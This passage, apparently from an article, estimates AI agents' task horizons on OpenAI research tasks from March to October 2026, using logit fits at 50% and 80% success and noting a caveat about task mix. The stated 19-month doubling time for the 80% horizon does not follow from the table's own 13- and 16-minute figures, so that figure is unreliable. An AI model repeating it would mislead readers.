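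In October, the logits were −0.16 and −0.62, so each doubling of task length lowered the logit by 0.46. The curve crosses 50% (logit 0) about a third of a doubling below 2.8 hours, and 80% (logit 1.39) about 3.4 doublings below 2.8 hours.

| Calculated horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
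| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely changed. This supports Naam's claim at the success rate he chose. The agents became much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending a line through two points to tasks far shorter than either point.

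According to iXBT, OpenAI also warned that its researchers may have given agents a different mix of tasks as the models improved. If they delegated harder work in October than in March, both doubling times are too long.
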